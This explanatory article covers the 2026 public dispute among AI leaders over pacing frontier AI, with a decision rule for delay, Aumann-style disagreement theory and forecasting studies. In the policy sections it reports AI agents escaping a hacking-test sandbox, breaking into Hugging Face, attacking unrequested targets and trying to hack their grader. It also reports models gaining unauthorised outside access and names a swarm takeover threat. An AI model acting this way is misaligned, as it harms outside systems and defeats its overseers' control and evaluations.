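# Why AI Leaders Disagree in Public About the Pace of AI Development

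## Who wants AI development slowed and who does not

In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies disagreed publicly about how fast to develop frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI soon said they agreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed an industry-wide slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also opposed one, but in milder terms, and President Donald Trump rejected the idea. The proposals were still changing on 30 November, when Amodei outlined a law and OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

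Supporters use the term "pacing" for deliberately limiting how fast frontier models become more capable, without stopping development. The argument is partly about internal models, which a company has trained and may use itself but has not released, and partly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human help. The leaders use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" loosely, so their differing statements about whether it is happening can both be true. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) applies it to AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI and says this is starting to happen across the industry. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports OpenAI's position that the fully autonomous form is not happening today, although AI already speeds up parts of the company's research.

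Four explanations could account for the split. The leaders may have seen different private evidence about AI capabilities or risks, held by their companies and impossible for outsiders to check. Each may favour the policy that is profitable for his own company. They may be applying beliefs about technology and government that they held long before 2026. Or their statements may be strategic signals, meant more to influence regulators, rivals, investors or recruits than to report what the speaker thinks. More than one explanation can apply to the same person.

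### The July letter

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision, had escaped a closed environment for testing their hacking ability, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. OpenAI had run them with fewer safeguards than its released models have, because the tests were meant to find the most the agents could do. The same month, Sharma reports, Anthropic said its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three cases during evaluations.

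Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made the first large joint appeal on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei, his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). A day later, the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 names and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the appeal as companies (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

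The letter "Pacing the Frontier" asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not yet ask anyone to slow down. It makes this request because the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, with effects on the speed of progress that nobody can predict well. In a passage that Reece (2026) quoted on his blog, the letter says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. It is easier to support having the option to slow down than to support a slowdown, which may be part of why so many people with different views signed the letter.

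Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went slightly further on 29 July. He told reporters at the US Capitol that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI as models grow more capable, and that doing so was "in everyone's interest". OpenAI had also helped word the letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The dilemma, which the signatories themselves concede, is that no lab can slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals.

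Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind, published his own proposal in July. He warned that capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of them, and he named cyber, biological and nuclear risks. He called for an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe.

### Amodei's essay of 12 September

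The letter had asked for the means to slow down. Amodei now wrote that companies should use them: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He adds that progress will still seem fast, and that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take the time they need to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. (To align a model is to make its behaviour match what its developers intend.)

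Amodei gives two reasons for having changed his mind "over the last few months". The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI does more of the work of building AI. He writes that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second is the Hugging Face break-in. He writes that the agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their performance. The damage was small, but he worries that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

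He also explains why he did not support slowing AI in 2023, when people were already proposing it. In his view, the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, whereas current models provide plenty of evidence of what goes wrong. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

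The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of embedded evaluators, independent assessors working inside the company, ongoing access close to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
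3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, so far as they can verify compliance.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that, in addition to the third step, Amodei backs restrictions on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stronger protection against model theft. These measures are meant to keep China from overtaking the United States and its allies during a slowdown.

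### Support, with conditions

Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. However, their leaders did not all endorse the same thing. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects their posts.

Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators with employee-like access. A day later he qualified this, writing that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting. He and Amodei disagree less than this suggests, since Amodei had also written that companies should set standards voluntarily during the slower process of legislation.

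Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and the AI lab SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), wrote "Dario is right" but did not say which steps he had in mind. He reshared a July interview in which he had advocated giving competitors early access to one another's models so they could look for security risks before release. Amodei instead wants the inspections done by third parties that have no models of their own to sell.

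Hassabis thought the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that the details needed working through. He tied his support to the standards body he had proposed in July, which would write test protocols and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security.

Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, has the least clear position of the supporters. In the posts quoted by the Indian Express, he endorsed Amodei's means of checking companies more clearly than the slower pace. He backed independent auditors and efforts to make the proposals "more than just talk", but he also wanted to spread AI's benefits faster, see open-source models thrive alongside closed ones, and keep a handful of entities from controlling the technology.

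### Opposition in the industry and in government

Huang had been dismissive before the essay. At a conference in San Francisco in early September, he said that AI labs were stressing security because they planned to sell cybersecurity products: "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?"

*Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports talks that Amodei and Huang gave on 15 September at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. Amodei compared AI companies to carmakers and argued that when one firm has a safety incident, the others should examine their own records before attacking it. He also played down the drawbacks of going slower, saying that companies were so far using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value AI could give them even if it stopped improving. Huang, who spoke later, called the choice between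 speed and safety a false one and argued that companies can solve safety problems themselves, without new laws or a common slowdown. He said that a company that notices its product is unsafe should pause and fix it, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can".

Zuckerberg posted his view the same day, arguing that labs have "a strong natural incentive" to align their models because people will turn away from agents that ignore their instructions. He gave the example of Meta, which had delayed its agent Muse over safety and security concerns without calling on everyone else to act first. He added that Meta was devoting a significant majority of its computing power to serving people rather than to racing towards systems that recursively improve themselves. He did not rebut Amodei's plan point by point, and Quiroz-Gutierrez writes only that he "implied" a slowdown was unnecessary.

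Other critics objected more to who would be in charge than to slowing down. The investor David Sacks, a frequent critic of Amodei, asked why companies needed the government at all. He wrote that if they wanted to avoid superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than humans), the easiest course was to agree not to build it. Amodei's supporters would answer that labs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which one that stops alone loses ground and changes little. That answer works better against Sacks's suggestion that one company stop than against a voluntary agreement among all of them, where competition law is the obstacle. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, raised that objection and described large firms asking to bend competition rules as "a cartel by any other name". Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company hit by the July break-in, said that a handful of labs would not solve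 AI safety in private. He did not reject the evaluators, however, and Hugging Face asked to join Anthropic's programme.

Trump rejected Amodei's plan, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." The newsletter also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. Trump's refusal did not extend to every part of the plan. The White House later issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocates measures similar to embedded evaluation across the industry, and took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

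### The two essays of 30 November

By the end of November the argument among supporters had moved from whether to pace to who should decide. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation with five principles. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out their content in Japanese:

- Companies assess risks when they begin to train a frontier model and when they begin to use it internally, as well as at release, and publish serious incidents.
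- A government agency, or a third party with government authorisation, tests and audits models. If a model poses unacceptable risks, the authorities can block its release, its training or its use inside the company.
- Embedded evaluators with employee-like access check safety measures and how the company runs them.
- A company that has trained a much more capable model waits about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the regulator can extend the wait.
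- A model that reaches a given level of capability must meet safety and security standards to match, or the authorities can stop its training or deployment.

The waiting period, the most novel of these, limits the speed of recursive self-improvement and gives human researchers time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they comply with it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had already delayed a training run and begun a trial of a shorter wait.

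Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". He writes that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely, though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Amodei does not say whether he would want a pause that every relevant party joined, so readers cannot tell how much of his objection is about China and how much is about pausing itself. Some politicians want stricter limits than Amodei does. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

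Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. They propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. They also propose that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that people can still monitor what the models do.

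OpenAI would set the thresholds using perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A score of ten means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely words. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Amodei still welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure.

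According to Diario TI, the main difference between the essays is that Amodei would have the law decide, while OpenAI would have labs decide by agreement. Altman and Brockman give governments no specific role and do not say where the first limit would lie, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. Altman welcomed a federal framework in September, so not specifying a role for governments does not necessarily mean he now opposes such a framework.

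His position had also broadened. In September he agreed to limit how fast AI improves. In November he also wanted to limit how capable it becomes, which could apply even if progress were slow. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about, but I am."

### The positions side by side

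| Speaker | Company or office | Position | Stated reason | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic, CEO | Slow capability growth without a halt; a law with power to block models and a 60–90 day wait | AI is speeding up AI research; the Hugging Face break-in | 12 September, 30 November |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI, CEO | Pace the frontier; admit evaluators; limit superintelligence relative to people | People could lose control of the future | 29 July, 12–13 September, 30 November |
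| Greg Brockman | OpenAI, president | Shared limits and capability thresholds | As Altman | 30 November |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX and SpaceXAI | Agrees with Amodei; rivals review one another's models | Competitors could spot security risks before release | July, 12 September |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind, chairman | Agrees with the direction; a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown | Capabilities are outrunning understanding | July, September |
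| Satya Nadella | Microsoft, CEO | Backs independent auditors; wants benefits to spread faster | A handful of entities must not control AI | 13 September |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia, CEO | No common slowdown or new laws; pause an unsafe product | Companies can have both speed and safety | 15 September |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta, CEO | No industry-wide slowdown needed; Meta delayed its own product | Customers reject misaligned agents | 15 September |
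| Donald Trump | US president | Rejects a slowdown | "Whoever wins AI wins" | September |

Huang resigned from Nvidia in November for reasons unrelated to this dispute and was back as chief executive on 23 November (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'*, 2026).

Huang, Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree about what a company should do when nobody has yet found a fault in its model. Huang thinks the company should go ahead, while Amodei thinks it should wait because finding faults takes longer than companies now allow. Neither Huang nor Zuckerberg defends releasing dangerous products, and Amodei does not want to stop development.

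Zuckerberg, Amodei and Huang differ most over internal models. Zuckerberg relies on customers to punish bad behaviour, but customers never use internal models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in a test. Amodei's rules therefore begin with training and internal use. Huang's rule could in principle cover internal models too, since a company can pause them, but it leaves the company to notice the danger itself.

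## How people come to disagree with the same evidence or with different evidence

Whether to slow AI development is a question of policy, and anyone who answers it makes several separate judgments, at least implicitly:

- what AI systems can do now
- how fast they will improve
- how likely they are to cause serious harm
- how much of that harm a delay would prevent
- what the delay would cost
- who should decide on the delay and enforce it

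A company's private evidence is mainly about what its models can do now and how fast they are improving. Anthropic can measure how well an unreleased model writes code, but it has no comparable way to measure what governments would do with an extra year or how far Chinese labs would advance in that time. Two leaders could therefore read the same internal test results and still take opposite sides.

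AI leaders also worry about different harms. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* compares proposals that AI executives published in July 2026 and calls them "competing theories of danger". According to Axios, Huang and Zuckerberg fear that concentrated control will weaken America and empower a few gatekeepers, while Amodei and other supporters of pacing fear that powerful capabilities will spread faster than companies or governments can contain them. Better measurements of today's models would not settle which danger is greater.

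### When a delay is worth its cost

A simple rule makes the judgments easier to compare. Favour a delay if

r × L > c + g

r is the amount by which the delay cuts the probability of a catastrophe, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, c is the value of the benefits given up while waiting, and g is what rivals gain at the expense of whoever waits. L, c and g must be in the same units. The numbers below are invented.

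| Case | r | L | c | g | r × L | c + g | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals gain little | 2% | 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 10 | Favour delay |
| Rivals gain a lot | 2% | 1,000 | 5 | 30 | 20 | 35 | Oppose delay |
| Delay prevents little | 0.1% | 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 10 | Oppose delay |

One person opposes a delay because he expects rivals to gain a lot from it, though he agrees with its supporters about how much it would improve safety. Another opposes it because he thinks it would prevent little harm. An outsider who hears only that both oppose a slowdown cannot tell their reasons apart or know what evidence they rely on.

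The quantity r is the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the share of that probability a delay would remove. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and thinks a delay would remove a tenth of it has an r of 2%, and so does someone who puts the risk at 4% and thinks a delay would remove half. Someone who thinks catastrophe very likely but expects everyone to waste the extra time has an r close to zero and should oppose waiting. Amodei gave this kind of reason for not supporting a slowdown in 2023, saying that researchers could not yet have used the time well. His r could have risen since then even if his estimate of the danger had stayed the same.

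The value of r can also be negative. If the catastrophe a person fears is a handful of companies controlling AI, a slowdown run by those companies might make it more likely.

The value of g is lower when all the leading labs wait together, so a chief executive can, without contradiction, favour a joint slowdown and refuse to slow down alone. The restrictions on chip sales to China that Amodei supports would lower g in a similar way.

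The rule has two weaknesses. It treats delay as a single decision, whereas a company can wait, learn something and decide again. It also requires one number for r, which may be more precision than anyone has. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this second problem with a six-sided die. One side has a star, three more might have one, and the other two do not. A person might reasonably answer one in six when asked how confident to be that a star will come up, but four in six when asked whether one could. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. Suppose the evidence supports an r of only 0.1% but allows for 2%. With c and g both at 5, the low figure counts against a delay and the high one in favour, so two people who agree on everything that is known can still choose differently.

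### Why a shared starting point should lead to agreement

Under the rule, people can agree on every fact and still disagree on policy, because they may value the losses and benefits differently. Disagreement about the facts is harder to explain. People may disagree, for example, about the claim that AI systems will do most AI research within two years. A person's prior is the probability they give the claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards.

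Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors are common knowledge, then their posteriors are equal, even if they started from quite different information. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. If two people trust each other and tell each other their posteriors, those posteriors become common knowledge.

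If Ana and Ben share a prior, it cannot be common knowledge that Ana gives a claim 80% and Ben gives it 20%. Suppose it were, and consider all the situations compatible with that common knowledge. Ana might have observed different things in different situations, but every one of those observations leaves her at 80%, so the probability of the claim averaged over all the situations is 80%. The same reasoning about Ben's observations gives 20%. This is a contradiction, because under a shared prior the claim can have only one probability over the same set of situations.

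A worked example shows how each can learn from the other's opinion. Ana and Ben both start at 50%. Each runs a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, and the errors of one test are independent of the errors of the other. Ana's result supports the claim and Ben's counts against it. A supporting result is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false (80% against 20%). This figure is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies Ana's initial odds of 1 to 1, which become 4 to 1, or 80%. Ben's odds become 1 to 4, or 20%. When they exchange these opinions, each can infer the other's test result. The results cancel out, and both return to 50%. (This way of updating is Bayes' rule, and theorists call someone who always follows it a Bayesian.)

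Now suppose Ana's test is 90% reliable and Ben's is 70%. Before they talk, Ana's estimate is 90% and Ben's is 30%. Her result multiplies the odds by 9 and his divides them by about 2.33, so the combined odds are about 3.86 to 1, and both end at about 79%. Averaging their opinions would have given 60%, so the theorem doesn't support simply meeting in the middle. If one lab has much better evidence than another, the leader of the less informed lab should move most of the way toward the other leader's view.

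A person can combine someone else's estimate with his own only if he knows how good the other's evidence is. Aumann's example is a coin whose bias nobody knows, where every possible bias is equally likely at the start. Someone who sees one toss land heads should put the chance of heads on the next toss at two in three, and so should someone who sees three heads and a tail. A listener who hears only "two in three" cannot tell whether it rests on one toss or four. If he has seen a different toss land tails, he should settle on one half if the other person saw one toss, and on four sevenths, about 57%, if the other saw four. When neither knows how many tosses the other saw, Aumann writes, each may be inclined to give more weight to his own. When a chief executive announces that AI progress has sped up, rivals likewise cannot tell how much evidence the claim rests on.

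### How exchanging opinions produces agreement

Aumann expected that people in this position could keep exchanging revised opinions until they agreed. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that this works for two people who share a prior, if each has a finite number of possible observations.

A card game adapted from an example that Aumann used for a related purpose shows how people with different evidence can disagree. Somebody draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, at random, and the claim is that the card is a 1 or a 4. Ana learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Ben learns only whether it is the 4. The card drawn is the 1. Ana knows it is low, so she gives the claim a probability of one half. Ben knows it is not the 4, so he gives it a probability of one third.

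Each can already work out the other's opinion. Ana knows that Ben has not seen a 4, and Ben knows that Ana would say one half whether she had seen a low card or a high one. They still disagree because their opinions are not yet common knowledge. Ben thinks the card may be the 3. If it were, Ana would think it might be the 4, and so that Ben might be certain of the claim.

Then Ben says "one third" aloud, which rules out the 4 for both of them. Ana repeats "one half". If she had seen a high card, she would now know it was the 3 and would say zero, so Ben infers that the card is low and raises his own estimate to one half. Ana gave Ben the information he lacked by repeating an opinion that had not changed.

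Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such exchanges can take any number of rounds, with both people repeating the same conflicting opinions until they suddenly agree. They may also settle on a different figure from the one they would have reached by pooling their evidence. Both complications are rare, however, and the researchers find that with probability 1 a single step takes the two people to the figure that pooling would have given. Months of public disagreement between AI leaders would therefore be hard to explain as an unusually slow exchange of this sort.

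### Which assumption fails

Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, derived a test from the same theory. If people share a prior, none of them can publicly predict whether another person's next estimate will be higher or lower than their own. If Ana could foresee that Ben's next estimate would be lower than hers, she should already have lowered hers. But after September 2026, few people would have hesitated to predict that Huang's next remark about the dangers of AI would be less worried than Amodei's. The test does not strictly apply, because it concerns probabilities and the leaders mostly state policies, but it suggests that at least one of the theorem's assumptions fails for them.

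*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews which assumptions matter and finds that many can be dropped. People do not need to know each other's exact estimates, as long as both know that one estimate is at least as high as the other. They do not need to be certain that the other is sincere, although the less certain they are, the further apart they can remain. They do not even need to be fully rational. The paper gives the example of a company with many irrational employees and a truth-seeking chief executive, who treats what his staff tell him as data and corrects for their biases. In official statements, he would not knowingly disagree with a similar chief executive at another company.

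They find the assumption that people share a prior indispensable. Bayesians with different priors can disagree indefinitely, whether or not they have the same information.

The four explanations of the leaders' split break different assumptions, though private evidence breaks none by itself. It can keep sincere leaders in disagreement only while something prevents their opinions from becoming common knowledge. For instance, their public statements may be too vague to convey a probability, or rivals may not believe a statement or know how much evidence it rests on. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the obstacles to sharing data can also prevent people from making their honest estimates common knowledge. So to show that secret knowledge inside AI companies explains the dispute, one would have to show both that it exists and why the leaders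 have not inferred it from one another's opinions.

Strategic signalling can separate what a person says from what he believes. If a statement is cheap talk, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can verify it, listeners may learn little from it about what he believes after seeing the evidence. Two leaders could therefore agree about the risk in private but disagree in public.

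Financial interest can lead a person to say what he does not believe, which has the same effect as signalling. It can also shape the belief itself through motivated reasoning, in which a person sincerely reaches the conclusion that suits him. This violates the theory's assumption that people form beliefs only to get as close as possible to the truth. Finally, financial interest can make a delay more expensive for him than for others. In that case c and g differ, and the two sides may agree on every fact.

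Long-held beliefs can keep two people from sharing a prior even when both give a claim a 50% chance of being true, because a prior also includes beliefs about how evidence comes about. Suppose two people each give a 50% chance to the claim that current AI agents are dangerously hard to control, and both then read about the Hugging Face break-in. One thinks such an incident is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, and moves to 80%. The other thinks that agents running with reduced safeguards in a hacking test would have done much the same whether or not the claim is true, and stays at 50%. Somebody impressed that OpenAI found and disclosed the incident might even become less worried. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) observe in *Diverging Opinions* that people often draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence and polarise over time, and that their disagreements persist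 even when they are common knowledge.

### Whether different priors are reasonable

The economist John Harsanyi held that differences between people's probabilities should come only from differences in their information. On that view, a leader who disagrees with an equally informed rival has made a mistake. Aumann assumed shared priors for his theorem but was not sure the assumption was right. He noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily, and that this, together with his theorem, might be taken as evidence against Harsanyi's view. He did not think this evidence conclusive, because people may respect each other's intelligence and still suspect each other of systematic errors. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to him that people may also disregard information that is unpleasant or does not fit what they already think.

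Others hold that priors are like tastes, and that none can be called more rational than another. But as Cowen and Hanson note, evidence rarely settles a disputed question completely, so if every prior is acceptable, almost every belief is too. They also report an argument based on the origins of priors. If a man learned that a memory error had changed one of his long-held beliefs, he would probably want to correct the belief. It is unclear why he should be more attached to a belief that came from an equally random process early in life.

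Cowen and Hanson leave the question of rationality open and ask whether typical disagreements are honest. They call a disagreement honest if the parties respect each other's relevant abilities and take each other's stated opinions as their best estimates of the truth. They call it dishonest if it arises mainly because people break the standards of reasoning they hold others to, which people can do without lying.

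They suspect that the main cause is the self-favouring prior, a belief that one reasons better than other people, held without evidence. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors considered themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. People readily criticise such beliefs in others. If John thinks he reasons better than Mary merely because he is John, he must admit that he would have thought the reverse if he were Mary. One general belief of this sort, combined with random influences on what people think about particular topics, could produce endless disagreements.

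The argument could apply to the disagreement over which AI lab should slow down. If two chief executives each believe, without good evidence, that their own lab is the more careful one, they will disagree about this however much data they share. Both can be sincere, and neither needs a financial motive. However, Cowen and Hanson's evidence is informal. They rely on what they call stylised facts about human disagreement, admit that some may be wrong, and offer their conclusion tentatively.

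### An experiment on disagreement about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tried to find the causes of disagreement about AI by getting people who disagree to work together. In 2022 it ran a tournament on threats to humanity for subject experts and "superforecasters", generalists with proven forecasting records. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of discussion did not materially move either side, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The paper describes this result as puzzling if participants were Bayesians. It is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views on questions where nobody would soon prove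 them wrong.

Critics suggested that the two sides had not talked enough, or that the tournament lacked people who could make a compelling case for AI risk. FRI therefore ran a smaller study in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The participants were 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two subject experts) and 11 "concerned" people (AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field). Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

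The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant's forecast fell from 25% to 20%, but persuasion was not the main reason. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited the response of policymakers and the public to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to have caused the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

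Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their views about 2100. One of the strongest of about 250 ideas was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding would make the sceptics more worried, and a negative one would reassure the concerned. Averaged over both answers, weighted by how likely participants thought each was, the gap for the median pair would narrow from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

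That figure understates how far some people might move. A tenfold rise in a sceptic's estimate, from 0.1% to 1%, would be a large change of mind but would close the gap by less than one percentage point. The figure is also an average over both possible answers, so a surprising result could have a larger effect. It reflects what participants in 2023 expected to think, before most of the evidence now at issue existed. The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more than theoretical arguments. The Hugging Face break-in is closer to such a demonstration than anything available to them then, although it is not the finding specified in the METR question.

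Despite their different headline numbers, the two groups gave similar forecasts for some long-run outcomes. Both thought it likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic, 88% for the median concerned participant). When FRI asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median was 30% for sceptics and 40% for concerned participants. They disagreed about timing. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

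Rosenberg and colleagues found more general differences behind these. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that have often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species and put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. We would expect this if the two groups had different priors. The study also found that people's views might follow their peers', since each group said it would learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds.

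Agreement about policy did not always depend on agreement about risk. One participant thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". In the delay rule, L was so large for this person that the difference in probability hardly mattered.

The study included only 22 people, whom FRI selected because they disagreed, so it cannot show how common each cause of disagreement is. It does show that informed people can disagree by a factor of more than a hundred after two months of discussing shared material, so large and lasting disagreement about AI does not require secret evidence. Limited convergence also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents, found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24%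 reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It finds that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, so short-term accuracy gives little reason to prefer either group's long-term view. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from 2026, found that the two groups forecast similar progress on most questions, and that experts usually expected more where they differed.

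*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the imminent superintelligence that lab leaders have warned about. Lab leaders may have seen evidence that the panel had not, but people who already expected rapid progress may also have been more likely to found or join an AI lab.

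## What AI companies know that the public does not

AI companies have evidence that outside forecasters lack. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published an unusually detailed account of such evidence after eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. Someone who followed only released models could have missed much of this change, although Anthropic had been describing parts of it publicly for months.

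### Kinds of private evidence

A frontier company has five main kinds of evidence that outsiders mostly lack:

- Internal models: staff can test a new model and use it in their work before the public learns how capable it is.
- Training results: the company knows how much computing power each training run used, which new methods worked and how much they improved the model.
- Forecasts: staff predict how well the next model will perform before they have finished training it.
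- Incidents: internal monitoring picks up misbehaviour by models, including cases that harm nobody outside.
- Use of AI by staff: the company can see how much of its research AI does, and how well.

AI companies publish some of what they know. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions its agents made that month and found that its monitoring system had blocked roughly one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system flagged records of past activity, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. Anthropic's staff can read the records to find out how dangerous the blocked actions were, which outsiders cannot judge from totals like these.

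Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. Its model Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while humans oversee the work. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured.

A developer can learn more than its customers even from a model it has released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. A company can therefore test what a very large number of copies of a model can achieve together, which few customers could afford to do.

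### How long a model can exist before release

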